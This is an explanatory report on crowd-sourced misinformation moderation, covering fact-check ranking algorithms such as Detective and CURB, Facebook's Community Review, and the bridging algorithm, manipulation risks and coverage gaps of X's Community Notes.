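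The team tested Detective on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users, but simulated the news, its spread and the flags. On each of 100 simulated days, 25 new items appeared, about a fifth of them false, and an expert checked five items. About a third of the users were right 90% of the time, a third were wrong 90% of the time, and the rest guessed. Detective prevented nearly as many views of false news as a hypothetical rule based on perfect information about which items were false. A rule that ignored the flags and selected the items with the most views to come did clearly worse. Detective also worked when most users were hostile, while the performance of a version that gave all users' flags equal weight deteriorated.

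The simulation made Detective's task easier than it would be on a real platform. The expert could check about as many items per day as there were new false ones, which no platform can expect. The hostile users were also wrong 90% of the time on every topic, so Detective could learn to treat their flags as evidence that an item was true. A real manipulator might flag honestly for months and lie only about the items that matter to them.

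### CURB and the timing of checks

Waiting for more flags on an item gives better evidence but lets more people see it. *Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News and Misinformation* (Kim, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) presents CURB, an algorithm for handling this trade-off. While Detective picks a fixed number of items at the end of each day, CURB can send an item to the fact-checkers at any time. CURB treats all users as equally reliable.

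CURB sends items at random times, and the chance of sending an item in the next short interval is proportional to

*V* × [*p*<sub>0</sub> + (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × *s*]

Here *V* is the number of views per hour and *s* is the share of viewers who have flagged the item. A Beta prior keeps *s* stable while the item has few views. The probability that an item is false is *p*<sub>1</sub> if a typical user flags it and *p*<sub>0</sub> if they don't. The platform estimates both from past fact-checks. The whole expression estimates how many views of misinformation the item causes per hour. A separate setting makes checks more or less frequent overall, depending on how costly they are.

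In the running example, *p*<sub>1</sub> is 47% and *p*<sub>0</sub> is 6.6%. The term in brackets is 0.23 for a typical false item, which 40% of viewers flag, and 0.09 for a typical true item, which 5% flag. A true item with 2,700 views per hour is therefore as likely to be checked next as a false item with 1,000.

This difference is surprisingly small. If 400 of 1,000 independent viewers had flagged an item, Bayes' rule would make it practically certain that the item was false. CURB averages the evidence from individual viewers, so its estimate can never exceed 47%, however many viewers flag the item. Kim and colleagues present this as a strength, because it makes the algorithm cautious about viral stories even when the evidence against them is weak. That caution is sensible if many flags come from people who copy one another, but it uses scarce checks on popular true stories.

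The team tested CURB on real posts and reshares from Twitter and Weibo, a Chinese social network. After filtering, the data contained 7 false and 39 genuine stories from Twitter, and 23 false and 133 genuine ones from Weibo. The data didn't record who had seen or flagged each story, so the team simulated both. CURB did about as well as a version that was given each story's true flagging rate. In most cases it did better than rules based only on the number of flags, the share of viewers who flagged or the number of views. It also stopped false stories before they went viral, which the simpler rules did not.

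The simulated users flagged 30% of false stories and 1% of true ones, so a single flag multiplied the odds that a story was false by 30. The team also assumed instant verdicts and excluded stories with more than 3,000 posts or reshares, the ones a platform would most want to catch. In the comparison of timing, the methods sent roughly a third of the Twitter stories and two fifths of the Weibo stories to fact-checkers, a far larger share than anyone could check across a whole platform.

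These tests show that combining flags with a forecast of how far an item will spread helps if the flags are informative, but they don't establish that either Detective or CURB works with real flags.

### Dividing a budget between laypeople and experts

A platform that pays for lay ratings instead of waiting for flags has to decide how to divide its spending between laypeople and experts. Nguyen, Wallace and Lease (2015) propose a method for this in *Combining Crowd and Expert Labels using Decision Theoretic Active Learning*. They tested it on judging which biomedical abstracts were relevant to a medical review, not on online claims.

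At each step, the method can buy either five crowd labels for a new item or an expert label for an item that the crowd has already judged. It scores each possible purchase by estimating how much it would reduce the expected harm from mistakes, then dividing that by the price. It is more likely to choose purchases with higher scores. A classifier, trained on the labels bought so far, labels the items that the budget doesn't cover.

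Suppose that letting a false claim through does 10 units of harm, rejecting a true one does 1, and an expert check costs as much as 100 lay ratings. If the crowd has called a claim true, with a 20% chance of being wrong, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. An expert check that removed all of this harm would remove 2/100 = 0.02 units for the price of each lay rating. If five lay ratings would reduce the expected harm from an unrated claim from 0.9 to 0.5, they would remove 0.4/5 = 0.08 units for the same price, so the platform should buy them first.

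The team used the same cost ratios on four collections of between 1,664 and 8,071 citations. The method did especially well with small budgets. On the two collections set aside for the final test, simpler rules later caught up with it or overtook it for a while. Buying only crowd labels reduced mistakes quickly at first but then stopped helping. Sending an item to the expert whenever crowd members disagreed with each other gave inconsistent results, partly because the crowd was sometimes unanimously wrong.

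This supports starting with laypeople and moving to experts as the remaining mistakes become harder to find. But the method assumes that experts are never wrong, which is much safer for medical reviewers, who agree on 96% to 97% of such decisions, than it would be for fact-checkers. It also treats all items as equally important, while a platform would need to give more weight to mistakes on widely viewed claims.

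### Facebook's queue and Community Review

Facebook has used flags to help choose what its partner fact-checkers see. By 2018 it was giving users who flagged false news a score between 0 and 1. A Facebook manager quoted by Boing Boing said the company might give more weight to people whose earlier flags had been confirmed by fact-checkers than to people who flagged articles indiscriminately. According to Gizmodo, many flags from trusted users could move a post up the fact-checkers' queue. This resembles the way Detective learns about users, although Facebook kept its criteria secret.

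The scores were a response to unreliable flagging. The same manager, Tessa Lyons, said in remarks reported by Columbia Journalism Review that people commonly flagged stories because they disagreed with the premise or wanted to target a publisher. Real flags are therefore probably much less informative than the simulated flags used to test CURB.

The queue was not very selective either. In 2019, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact published 96 fact-checks in its first six months in the programme. It rated 59 of them false, 19 a mixture of true and false, and the other 18 true, satire or opinion. The National Observer reports that most of the items Facebook supplied could not be fact-checked, many because they were opinions. A ranking rule for such a queue needs to estimate both whether an item contains a checkable claim and whether that claim is false.

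In December 2019 Facebook announced a pilot in the United States, later known as Community Review, that added a step before expert review (Silverman, 2019, *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster*). Software flagged suspicious posts using signals such as disbelieving comments and whether the page sharing the post had spread misinformation before. Paid reviewers then identified the main claim and looked for sources that supported or contradicted it. Fact-checkers could see the reviewers' collective assessment when choosing what to check. YouGov, a polling company, found that the pool of reviewers was representative of Facebook's American users, including in its political views.

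The reviewers were part-time contractors, according to Axios' *Facebook adding part-time fact-checking contractors* (2019). Lead Stories (2020), a fact-checking site, said the programme was still running and stressed that the reviewers did not write fact-checks.

Community Review's design had two limits. It relied on finding other reports, which works well against crude hoaxes. In Silverman's example, reviewers find no other source for a celebrity's death, or find that the celebrity is performing later that day. The method works less well for genuine scoops, which have no other source at first, and for well-established rumours, which have many. The programme also saved fact-checkers little checking work, because they still did their own official review. If a fact-checker spends one hour choosing a claim and five hours checking it, eliminating the first hour would increase output by only a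 fifth.

Outside the United States, Meta, Facebook's parent company, still uses flags and disbelieving comments to detect likely misinformation, according to its page *How fact-checking works*. Fact-checkers can also find posts themselves. When a post is labelled after a check, Meta adds the label to identical and nearly identical copies, so estimates of the check's benefit should count the views of all those copies.

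This arrangement is becoming less common. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme. In September 2026, it began testing its own version of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, with no expert verdict involved. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta hopes the notes will make fact-checkers unnecessary there but has given no timeline. Fourteen organisations in the region were still taking part in Meta's fact-checking programme at the time, according to LatamChequea (2026), a network of Latin American fact-checkers.

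### TruthSquad

In August 2010, the non-profit news site NewsTrust ran an experiment called TruthSquad, which used the crowd more to find evidence than to choose what to check. According to Poynter, a journalism institute that was one of its partners, editors picked a handful of quotes each day. Participants voted on whether each quote was true and posted links to evidence, and the editors then issued a verdict. The first pilot covered twelve quotes, according to the MacArthur Foundation.

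One claim checked by NewsTrust's Truthsquad project was Senator Orrin Hatch's statement that 87 million Americans would be "forced out of their coverage" by President Obama's health care plan. Of the 163 participants, 138 called it false and 11 called it true. A participant found the regulations that Hatch had misstated, and the editors relied on that evidence to rule the claim false. NewsTrust's founder reports in *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking? What We Learned from Truthsquad* (2010) that participants' answers generally matched the editors' verdicts. Participants could read the posted evidence and change their answers, so their votes don't show how well the crowd would have done alone.

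The crowd didn't save much work. Staff wrote two thirds of the reviews of linked stories and posted most of the links, and editors spent up to two days on a single quote. Full Fact's *Crowdsourced Factchecking* (2018) describes a similar problem at the European project FactcheckEU, where editors lost days in exchanges with volunteers and sometimes could have written the fact-check faster themselves. Volunteers also took the interesting topics quickly, so it was unclear who would check the dull but important ones.

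Full Fact concludes that volunteers are more useful for tasks that support the research than for the research itself. During the 2015 British election, 120 volunteers went through the media every day and extracted claims for its fact-checkers. Extracting claims is simple enough to do quickly, and professionals can quickly dismiss a poor suggestion, whereas correcting poor research takes much longer.

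### Missed claims, manipulation and expert mistakes

Experts can overrule a mistaken flag, but they won't be sent a false claim that nobody flags. Volunteers on X rate fewer notes about plausible, hard-to-check claims, and users probably flag such claims less often too. Detective can make this worse because it treats a user seeing a claim and not flagging it as evidence that the claim is true. If twenty of the users in the running example see a persuasive falsehood and none of them flags it, its estimated probability of being false falls from 10% to about 1 in 90,000.

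Users also notice different claims than professionals do. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts fact-checked by the news agency AFP's American bureau carried a community note.

Fact-checkers can estimate how much they are missing by checking a random sample of the items that the ranking left out. Suppose the queue leads them to 500 false items in a month, and 10 of a random 500 unchecked items are also false. If there are 100,000 unchecked items, about 2,000 of them are false, so coverage is 500/2,500, or 20%. Because the sample contains only ten false items, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 34%. Checking the sample takes time away from the most suspicious items, but without it a platform can't tell whether it has few false items or its users have stopped flagging them.

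Organised groups can exploit the queue in two ways. Three coordinated users with good records could raise the estimated probability that a true item is false from 10% to 98%, because Detective would treat their flags as independent. The expert would clear the item and the users' records would suffer, but the group would have wasted a check. It might also have reduced the item's audience for a while, since Meta may show suspected misinformation to fewer people before anyone reviews it. Full Fact worries about a slower kind of manipulation, in which well-funded campaigns use votes to steer fact-checkers towards claims that suit them. The choice of claims could then favour one side even if every verdict were correct.

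Coordinated silence is harder to detect. After two honest users flag a false item, the estimated probability that it is false might be 88%. Ten accomplices with good records can lower that to 7% by viewing the item and not flagging it. Experts may then never check the item, so the accomplices' records stay clean. A platform could limit the damage by capping how much silence can lower the estimate, or by counting silence only from users who have opened the item.

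Detective, CURB and the budget method all treat expert verdicts as correct, so an expert's mistake causes a different problem. If the expert wrongly calls a false item true, Detective lets it keep spreading and never has it checked again. It also rates the users who flagged the item as less reliable. Suppose a user has flagged only one of 20 items that experts called true, or 5%. After the expert's mistake, the record becomes two out of 21, or 9.5%. The user's next flag will multiply the odds that an item is false by about 4 instead of 8, and raise the probability for a new item from 10% to 32% instead of 47%.

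A platform could limit this damage by having a second fact-checker review some of the "true" verdicts, starting with those on items that reliable users had flagged.

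## Publishing only what opposed groups of raters agree on

X's Community Notes uses an algorithm to decide, from volunteers' ratings, which notes to show to everyone. The algorithms that rank claims for fact-checkers, by contrast, leave the final verdict to an expert. The Community Notes algorithm rewards agreement between raters who usually disagree, rather than a high average rating. This method is cross-viewpoint aggregation, which researchers often call "bridging".

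Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to one camp and 20 to the other, and two notes get these shares of "helpful" ratings.

| | Majority camp | Minority camp | Average of all raters | Average of the two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Note B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Averaging all the ratings puts note A first, although nearly everyone in the minority rejects it. Giving each camp equal weight, as in a politically balanced crowd, puts note B first. X can't weight the camps equally in a direct way because it doesn't use information about raters' politics. It infers their viewpoints entirely from how they have rated other notes (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*).

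### The scoring model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, present the model that Twitter developed for this. It predicts every rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The current version also counts "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. The formula is

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>

- *μ* is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
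- *i*<sub>u</sub> is the rater intercept. It is positive for lenient raters and negative for strict ones.
- *i*<sub>n</sub> is the note intercept, the part of the note's appeal that the other terms don't explain.
- *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub> are the rater factor and the note factor, which place raters and notes on a line. Their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

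For example, suppose the overall mean is 0.5, the rater and note intercepts are both 0.1, and the note factor is 0.4. A rater with a factor of 0.5 should give the note 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.9. An equally lenient rater with a factor of −0.5 should give it 0.5.

A note can get a high average rating from lenient raters or from raters who share its viewpoint. Publication therefore depends mainly on the note intercept, which measures the support that remains after allowing for both.

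The algorithm estimates all these numbers together. It starts from rough guesses and adjusts them in small steps to minimise

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The last two terms are penalties that keep the intercepts and factors small unless the ratings justify larger values. The penalty on intercepts, which also applies to the overall mean, is five times the penalty on factors, so the algorithm attributes support for a note to a shared viewpoint where it can. It gives the note a high intercept only if viewpoint doesn't explain the support.

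The table shows how strong this effect is for a note with six ratings. It assumes that the camps' factors are +1 and −1, that these raters would give a typical note 0.5, and that the algorithm estimates only the note's intercept and factor.

| Ratings | Note intercept |
|---|---|
| Six from one camp, all "helpful" | 0.08 |
| Three from each camp, all "helpful" | 0.49 |
| Five from one camp and one from the other, all "helpful" | 0.48 |
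| Five "helpful" from one camp, one "not helpful" from the other | 0.00 |

Six supporters from one camp barely raise the intercept. But with so few ratings, one person from the other camp can raise it from 0.00 to 0.48, so early scores are unreliable.

Under the same assumptions, note A in the first example gets an intercept of 0.00 and a factor of 0.40, while note B gets an intercept of 0.10 and a factor of zero. The cross-viewpoint rule therefore ranks B above A.

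Camp sizes can still matter, because the ratings alone don't determine where the zero point of the line is. If the majority's factor were +0.4 and the minority's −1.6, note A would fit just as well with an intercept of 0.24, which is its plain average minus 0.5, and it would rank above note B. The penalty on intercepts works against this solution, since a note with the opposite pattern of support would then need an intercept of −0.24. The penalty on factors favours it, because most raters would have factors closer to zero. The fit ends up somewhere in between, so a large majority can keep part of its advantage.

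### Thresholds and safeguards

In the 2022 version, Twitter labelled a note helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and not helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) say the current basic rule requires a helpful note to have an intercept above 0.4 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5.

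Neither note A nor note B would qualify. In the simplified example, a note needs approval averaging 90% across the two camps, such as 100% from one and 80% from the other. The real requirement differs because the algorithm estimates the baseline from the data, but it is also strict. Wojcik and colleagues set it high because they considered publishing a bad note worse than failing to publish a good one. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that only 11.5% of notes reached agreement on publication.

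The algorithm also screens raters. It ignores notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, fits the model once and gives the notes provisional labels. It then drops raters whose ratings matched these labels less than 66% of the time and fits the model again. In 2022, only ratings made before a note had a label counted towards this percentage, so that raters couldn't raise it by copying the label. Together with similar requirements for note writers, this screening removed about half of the raters. The September 2024 version of Community Notes' page *contributor scores* gives the same 66% minimum.

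Another safeguard deals with unreliable early scores. According to X's documentation from March 2025, every note waits at least 30 minutes before publication while more ratings come in. If a separate statistical model predicts that a note will soon lose its helpful status, the note can wait up to 180 minutes more. The model uses the number of helpful and unhelpful ratings from each side of the line, whether the ratings arrived in a burst, and how people rated other notes on the same post.

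The 0.40 threshold is the core of the rule, but the system had become more complicated by 2026. *Two Fault Lines* lists additional models for particular topics and groups of users, a minimum surplus of helpful ratings, and filters based on the reasons raters give. Public comments to Meta's Oversight Board (2025) describe a pilot, begun in November 2025, of a new way to combine note scores.

The same approach has spread to other platforms. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) says the company first built its version on X's open-source algorithm, and Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, describes the same basic rule. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that AI accounts now write some of the notes on X, and that people rate these notes the same way as others.

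### The case for requiring agreement

Before this model, Twitter recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so 17 of 20 raters from one camp could meet the threshold by themselves. Under the cross-viewpoint rule, they would need support from the other side, which makes it harder for a one-sided majority or an organised group to get a bad note published.

Wojcik and colleagues compared the two rules in a December 2021 survey of Twitter users. People who saw a note selected by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes selected by the old rule, the reduction was 22%, the same as for all tested notes combined. Republicans rated the new method's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than those selected by simpler rules, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

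The team used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so some of the chosen algorithm's advantage may have been luck. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. That survey also included notes that scored too low for publication, which may have weakened the result. The researchers worked at Twitter, but the company published its code and data, so others can check how the algorithm behaves.

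The other argument is legitimacy. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the designers says they wanted notes that would be found helpful "even by people who normally disagree". Wojcik's team cites a 2019 survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side. Republicans may find it harder to dismiss a note that other Republicans already support. Still, in the April survey, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful. The rule seems to reduce the gap between the parties but not eliminate it.

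### Why agreement differs from accuracy

The note intercept measures how widely people find a note helpful, and no term in the formula represents whether the note is true. In terms of the earlier error model, the factors absorb biases that separate the two camps, while biases they share stay in the intercept. If 95% of each camp believe the same rumour and approve of a note that repeats it, the note gets an intercept of about 0.45 in the simplified example and is eligible for publication. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not guarantee a minimum level of accuracy.

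The opposite mistake is to withhold a true note because one side rejects it. If note A is accurate and the minority dislikes it only because it corrects one of their politicians, the rule still gives it a low score, and more ratings in the same pattern would not help. Wojcik and colleagues warned that, in an extreme case, the system might work well only on trivial topics, although they had seen it produce good notes on contentious ones.

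Publication rates vary a great deal between topics. In the data that *Two Fault Lines* analyses, X had published 10.85% of all notes, but 27.2% of those on scams and fraud, 9.0% on COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% on elections, 6.7% on immigration and 6.3% on Israel and Gaza. Agreement is easier on scams and fraud because people in both camps dislike being defrauded.

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) studied 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. They found that the algorithm captured the main political divisions in 13 countries well and therefore published too few notes on polarising content, including notes about recent elections in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany.

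These studies don't show how many of the withheld notes deserved publication. Notes about elections may be worse on average than notes about scams, or may argue with opinions instead of correcting facts. But the rule will inevitably withhold some accurate notes, because it scores a true note that one side resents the same as a partisan note that one side rightly rejects.

### Disagreement along more than one line

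The model uses a single factor, so it can represent only one dimension of disagreement among raters. This was a reasonable choice in 2022, because notes had a median of only four ratings and adding a second factor reduced the prediction error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. Wojcik's team expected to add factors as the number of raters grew, but X still uses one.

*Two Fault Lines* tests this choice on far more data, fitting the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. It finds two main lines of disagreement. The first appears to divide left from right. The second most strongly separates notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine from notes on other topics, and the researchers interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

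A second factor can fit random noise, so they checked whether it helped to predict ratings the model had not seen. On a later set of 55.7 million ratings, it reduced the prediction error by 6%, about a quarter of the improvement from the first factor. A third factor reduced it by only 0.3%. In another test, they estimated raters' positions without using notes on COVID-19 or Ukraine, then predicted how the same people rated notes on those two subjects. The second factor improved these predictions more than the first did.

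This is strong evidence for a second kind of disagreement, but weaker evidence that it concerns trust in institutions, which the researchers did not measure directly. The second factor in the COVID-19 and Ukraine test also matched the one from the main analysis only loosely. Part of the difference could reflect raters' leniency, region or language. But the study cites Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that X's single factor lines up with left and right and partly with hostility to elites, as one would expect if one factor had to represent both.

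The second dividing line matters for publication. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people along the first line, X had published 71.5% of those that also divided people least along the second, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. A note that left-wing and right-wing readers like equally can therefore go unpublished because people who distrust institutions reject it.

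Adding a second factor would not be enough to get these notes published, because their intercepts stayed low when the researchers added one. X would also have to change its rule for publishing notes. It could require agreement along both lines, but that would withhold even more notes. If it instead accepted agreement along either line, it would publish more notes that correct health misinformation, but also notes that appeal to only one side of the dispute over institutions.

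### Notes that later disappear

The algorithm recalculates scores as ratings arrive, so a published note can later disappear. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues explain that X fixes a note's status two weeks after its creation. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found that 30.2% of 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later lost their helpful status.

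Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about health or politics, or on posts by verified users, people with many followers or left-leaning authors. Notes about science or the economy were more likely to last.

Displaying a note also immediately increased the number of ratings it received, by 90% for notes that later disappeared and by 17% for those that stayed. Raters whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while raters with the opposite record became more negative. These opposed raters gave only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display, but when the researchers removed their later ratings and reran the algorithm, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

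Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear mostly because of polarised or strategic rating, not because they are poor. That seems too strong, because removing a group that gives mostly negative ratings will usually raise a note's score, whether or not the group's objections are sound. That group's agreement is also what the rule is supposed to require. If a note loses its status once more of the group's members have rated it, the early ratings may have overstated its support.

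Some notes would disappear even if nobody changed their behaviour. X publishes a note when its score first passes the threshold, which is most likely to happen after a lucky run of ratings. Later ratings tend to bring the score down. Waiting longer before publishing reduces this problem but leaves the post uncorrected for longer. The study's data end in July 2024, so the share of notes that disappear may have changed since.

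### Biased and coordinated raters

Truong and colleagues tested X's algorithm on simulated ratings, for which they knew each note's true helpfulness and bias. When 2,000 raters each rated 2,000 notes and the population was not polarised, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

The results were much worse when the researchers simulated 20,000 notes and distributed the ratings as unevenly as on X. The algorithm then withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes in every condition they tried. It withheld more than 80% of them when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful.

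These simulated error rates are not estimates for X. The researchers counted a note as helpful if its true values met the algorithm's own criteria, so a note with a true intercept of 0.41 counted as an error if the algorithm estimated it at 0.39. Such near misses do little harm, but about a fifth of the notes above the threshold are within 0.1 of it in the distribution they used, so near misses can't account for a failure rate above 40%. The simulation is most useful for showing that the rule needs many ratings from a varied group, which volunteers often don't supply. Partisan raters seek out their opponents' notes, and Wack and colleagues found that notes on hard claims attract fewer ratings.

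The simulated system was also vulnerable to raters acting in bad faith. If 5% to 20% of raters deliberately marked down good notes, they could keep many of those notes from appearing. Screening out these raters worked well while they were rare. Once there were enough of them, they changed the consensus used to identify bad raters, so the algorithm stopped removing them.

On X, 5% of the 1.07 million raters in *Two Fault Lines* would be more than 50,000 accounts, a large campaign. But the most active 1% of raters supplied 23.1% of the ratings in the same data, so a group's influence doesn't depend only on its number of accounts. A group that cares about one subject could also make up a large share of the raters on a few notes.

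Some people appear to organize campaigns against notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a note as not helpful. The note, which corrected an unfounded claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, lost its helpful status after about a day. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the appeal caused the loss, since many notes lose their status anyway.

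With cross-viewpoint aggregation, an organised group can therefore block a good note more easily than it can publish a bad one. Publishing a note requires support from people who usually disagree with the group, while blocking one only requires making agreement look weaker than it is.

### Giving experts a role

The rule gives experts no special role, so a doctor's rating of a note about vaccines enters the formula in the same way as anyone else's. Experts mostly influence the result through the evidence that notes cite. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues report an earlier estimate that about a third of notes cite at least one fact-checking source.

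Screening raters can exclude experts. Suppose a doctor correctly judges ten notes about vaccines, but the crowd's provisional labels are wrong on four of them. The doctor matches only 60% of the labels, and the algorithm would drop all of the doctor's ratings unless ratings on other notes raised the score.

One remedy would be to score raters against notes that experts have checked, as in the reliability methods described earlier. Raters' influence would then depend on their accuracy, and a note would still need support from both sides. But people who distrust fact-checkers would then have reason to distrust the notes too. *Two Fault Lines* cites two proposals that avoid this problem by not using experts. One adds a quality score for each rater to the model, and the other gives more weight to raters who have proved reliable, even if they often disagree with the majority.

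Chuai and colleagues suggest a larger role for experts, who would check posts alongside the crowd and take the lead on high-stakes or politically charged ones. Experts would then lead where agreement is hardest to reach and notes disappear most often. The researchers did not test the idea, and experts are most likely to be accused of bias on politically charged posts.

The argument for experts is stronger where there are too few raters. *Two Fault Lines* found that notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and that X published 7.8% of the Greek-script notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, that rate would be 11.7%, slightly above the overall 10.85%. The study therefore recommends recruiting more raters in such languages and, where recruitment isn't enough, using fact-checking that doesn't depend on cross-viewpoint agreement. It advises against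 lowering the threshold, because small communities are the easiest for an organised group to take over.

A platform could also publish expert verdicts under a separate label when a widely viewed post has no published note. Readers would then know whether a correction came from a fact-checker or from raters who usually disagree, and experts could correct a divisive falsehood without waiting for both sides to agree.

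## Crowd notes and professional fact-checks on live platforms

Comparisons of crowd notes with professional fact-checks on live platforms have to measure coverage (the share of false or misleading claims that receive any verdict) and speed as well as accuracy. Most false posts on these platforms never receive a verdict, whereas every item in an experiment does, and a correct verdict that arrives two days late helps few readers.

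A platform's notes can be accurate but cover few false posts. Suppose that out of 1,000 false posts, 70 get a note and 97% of these notes are accurate. Readers see about 68 accurate corrections. Making every note accurate would add about two more, while doubling coverage at the same accuracy would add about 68.

### Early comparisons on Twitter and in Taiwan

Saeed and colleagues (2022) compared notes from Birdwatch (now Community Notes) with articles by professional fact-checkers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that the notes and articles agreed significantly more often than they disagreed.

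*Insights from a Comparative Study on the Variety, Velocity, Veracity, and Viability* (Zhao and Naaman, 2023) compares a volunteer fact-checking community in Taiwan with two professional sites. The volunteers were about as accurate as the professionals and much faster at answering new requests, but they covered different topics. For repeated requests, they often built on the professionals' earlier work.

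These results are encouraging, but as with fact-checking organisations, agreement on the claims that both groups chose to check is weak evidence of how much they would agree on the rest. High agreement is also easy to achieve because both groups mostly check claims that look wrong. If each group called 90% of the shared claims false, they would agree on 82% of them by chance.

### How many false posts get a note

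The most prominent figure for 2026 comes from the news-rating company NewsGuard, which announced about two weeks before the US midterm elections that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) explains that this is a percentage of sampled posts, not of claims. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that only 13 of the posts had a note, which implies a sample of 188 or 189. The posts spread 27 false claims, 23 of which had no note on any post. All 13 notes therefore concerned just four claims, so the percentage depends heavily on whether posts about a few claims received notes.

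NewsGuard, which publishes the *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker*, has a stake in this result because it sells professional reliability ratings, which become more valuable if platforms decide that volunteers are not enough. Other people can check whether a post has a note, but NewsGuard chose the claims. The exact calculation is also unclear. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports that the tracker found 382 appearances of the 27 claims on 12 platforms, 55% of them on X. That is about 210 posts on X, somewhat more than the headline figure implies.

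A study from the 2024 election makes the result more believable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, looked at 283 posts on X with election claims that independent fact-checkers had judged false or misleading. Fortune (2024) reported that 209 of them, or 74%, did not show accurate notes. This percentage understates the problem because it leaves out 54 posts for which no one had proposed an accurate note. According to The Spokesman-Review, volunteers had proposed accurate notes on the other 229, but X displayed them on only 20.

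| Posts that professionals had identified as false or misleading | Share with a public note |
|---|---|
| X, 2024 election, 283 posts with at least one proposed note | 7% (accurate notes only) |
| X, 2026 midterms, about 188 posts | 6.9% |
| X, posts fact-checked by the US bureau of the news agency AFP since April 2025 | 20.5% |
| Instagram, posts fact-checked by the same bureau | 3.0% |

The last two figures are from Mantzarlis, who publishes his analyses in Indicator, an outlet that covers online deception. X probably does better on AFP's list than on the election lists because AFP also checks less divisive topics. All four samples come from lists that professionals drew up, so they cannot include falsehoods that only volunteers caught.

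In the 2024 study, when a note was missing, volunteers had usually written an accurate correction that the publication rule held back, so a missing note shouldn't be counted as a wrong verdict. The same thing happened after the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, when a right-wing influencer posted screenshots of vote counts that were still updating and presented them as evidence of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. Officials and the Associated Press disputed the story, and fact-checkers quickly wrote about it. According to DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), people and AI systems both proposed notes, but none got enough agreement to be published.

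Disagreement is only part of the reason so few notes appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that 54% of undecided notes on X have fewer than ten ratings, effectively the minimum for publication. About 88% of all notes are undecided, so nearly half of all notes fail because too few people rate them. More raters could help these notes, but not necessarily those that one side rejects.

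The supply of volunteers may be getting less secure. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40% of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing notes a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The share of notes that X publishes has also been falling since May 2024.

Coverage is worst in languages with few volunteers. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*, analysed 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025. Five languages accounted for more than 90% of them. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no published notes. Seven languages spoken in India had fewer than 700 notes between them, although India is one of the countries with the most posts on X. Many Indians post in English,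 and India had joined the programme only in April 2024, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

### Meta's notes and the question of volume

Meta responded to criticism of its coverage by telling Mantzarlis that, on a given day, it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under its former American fact-checking programme. It also said its notes are newer than X's and need time to become established.

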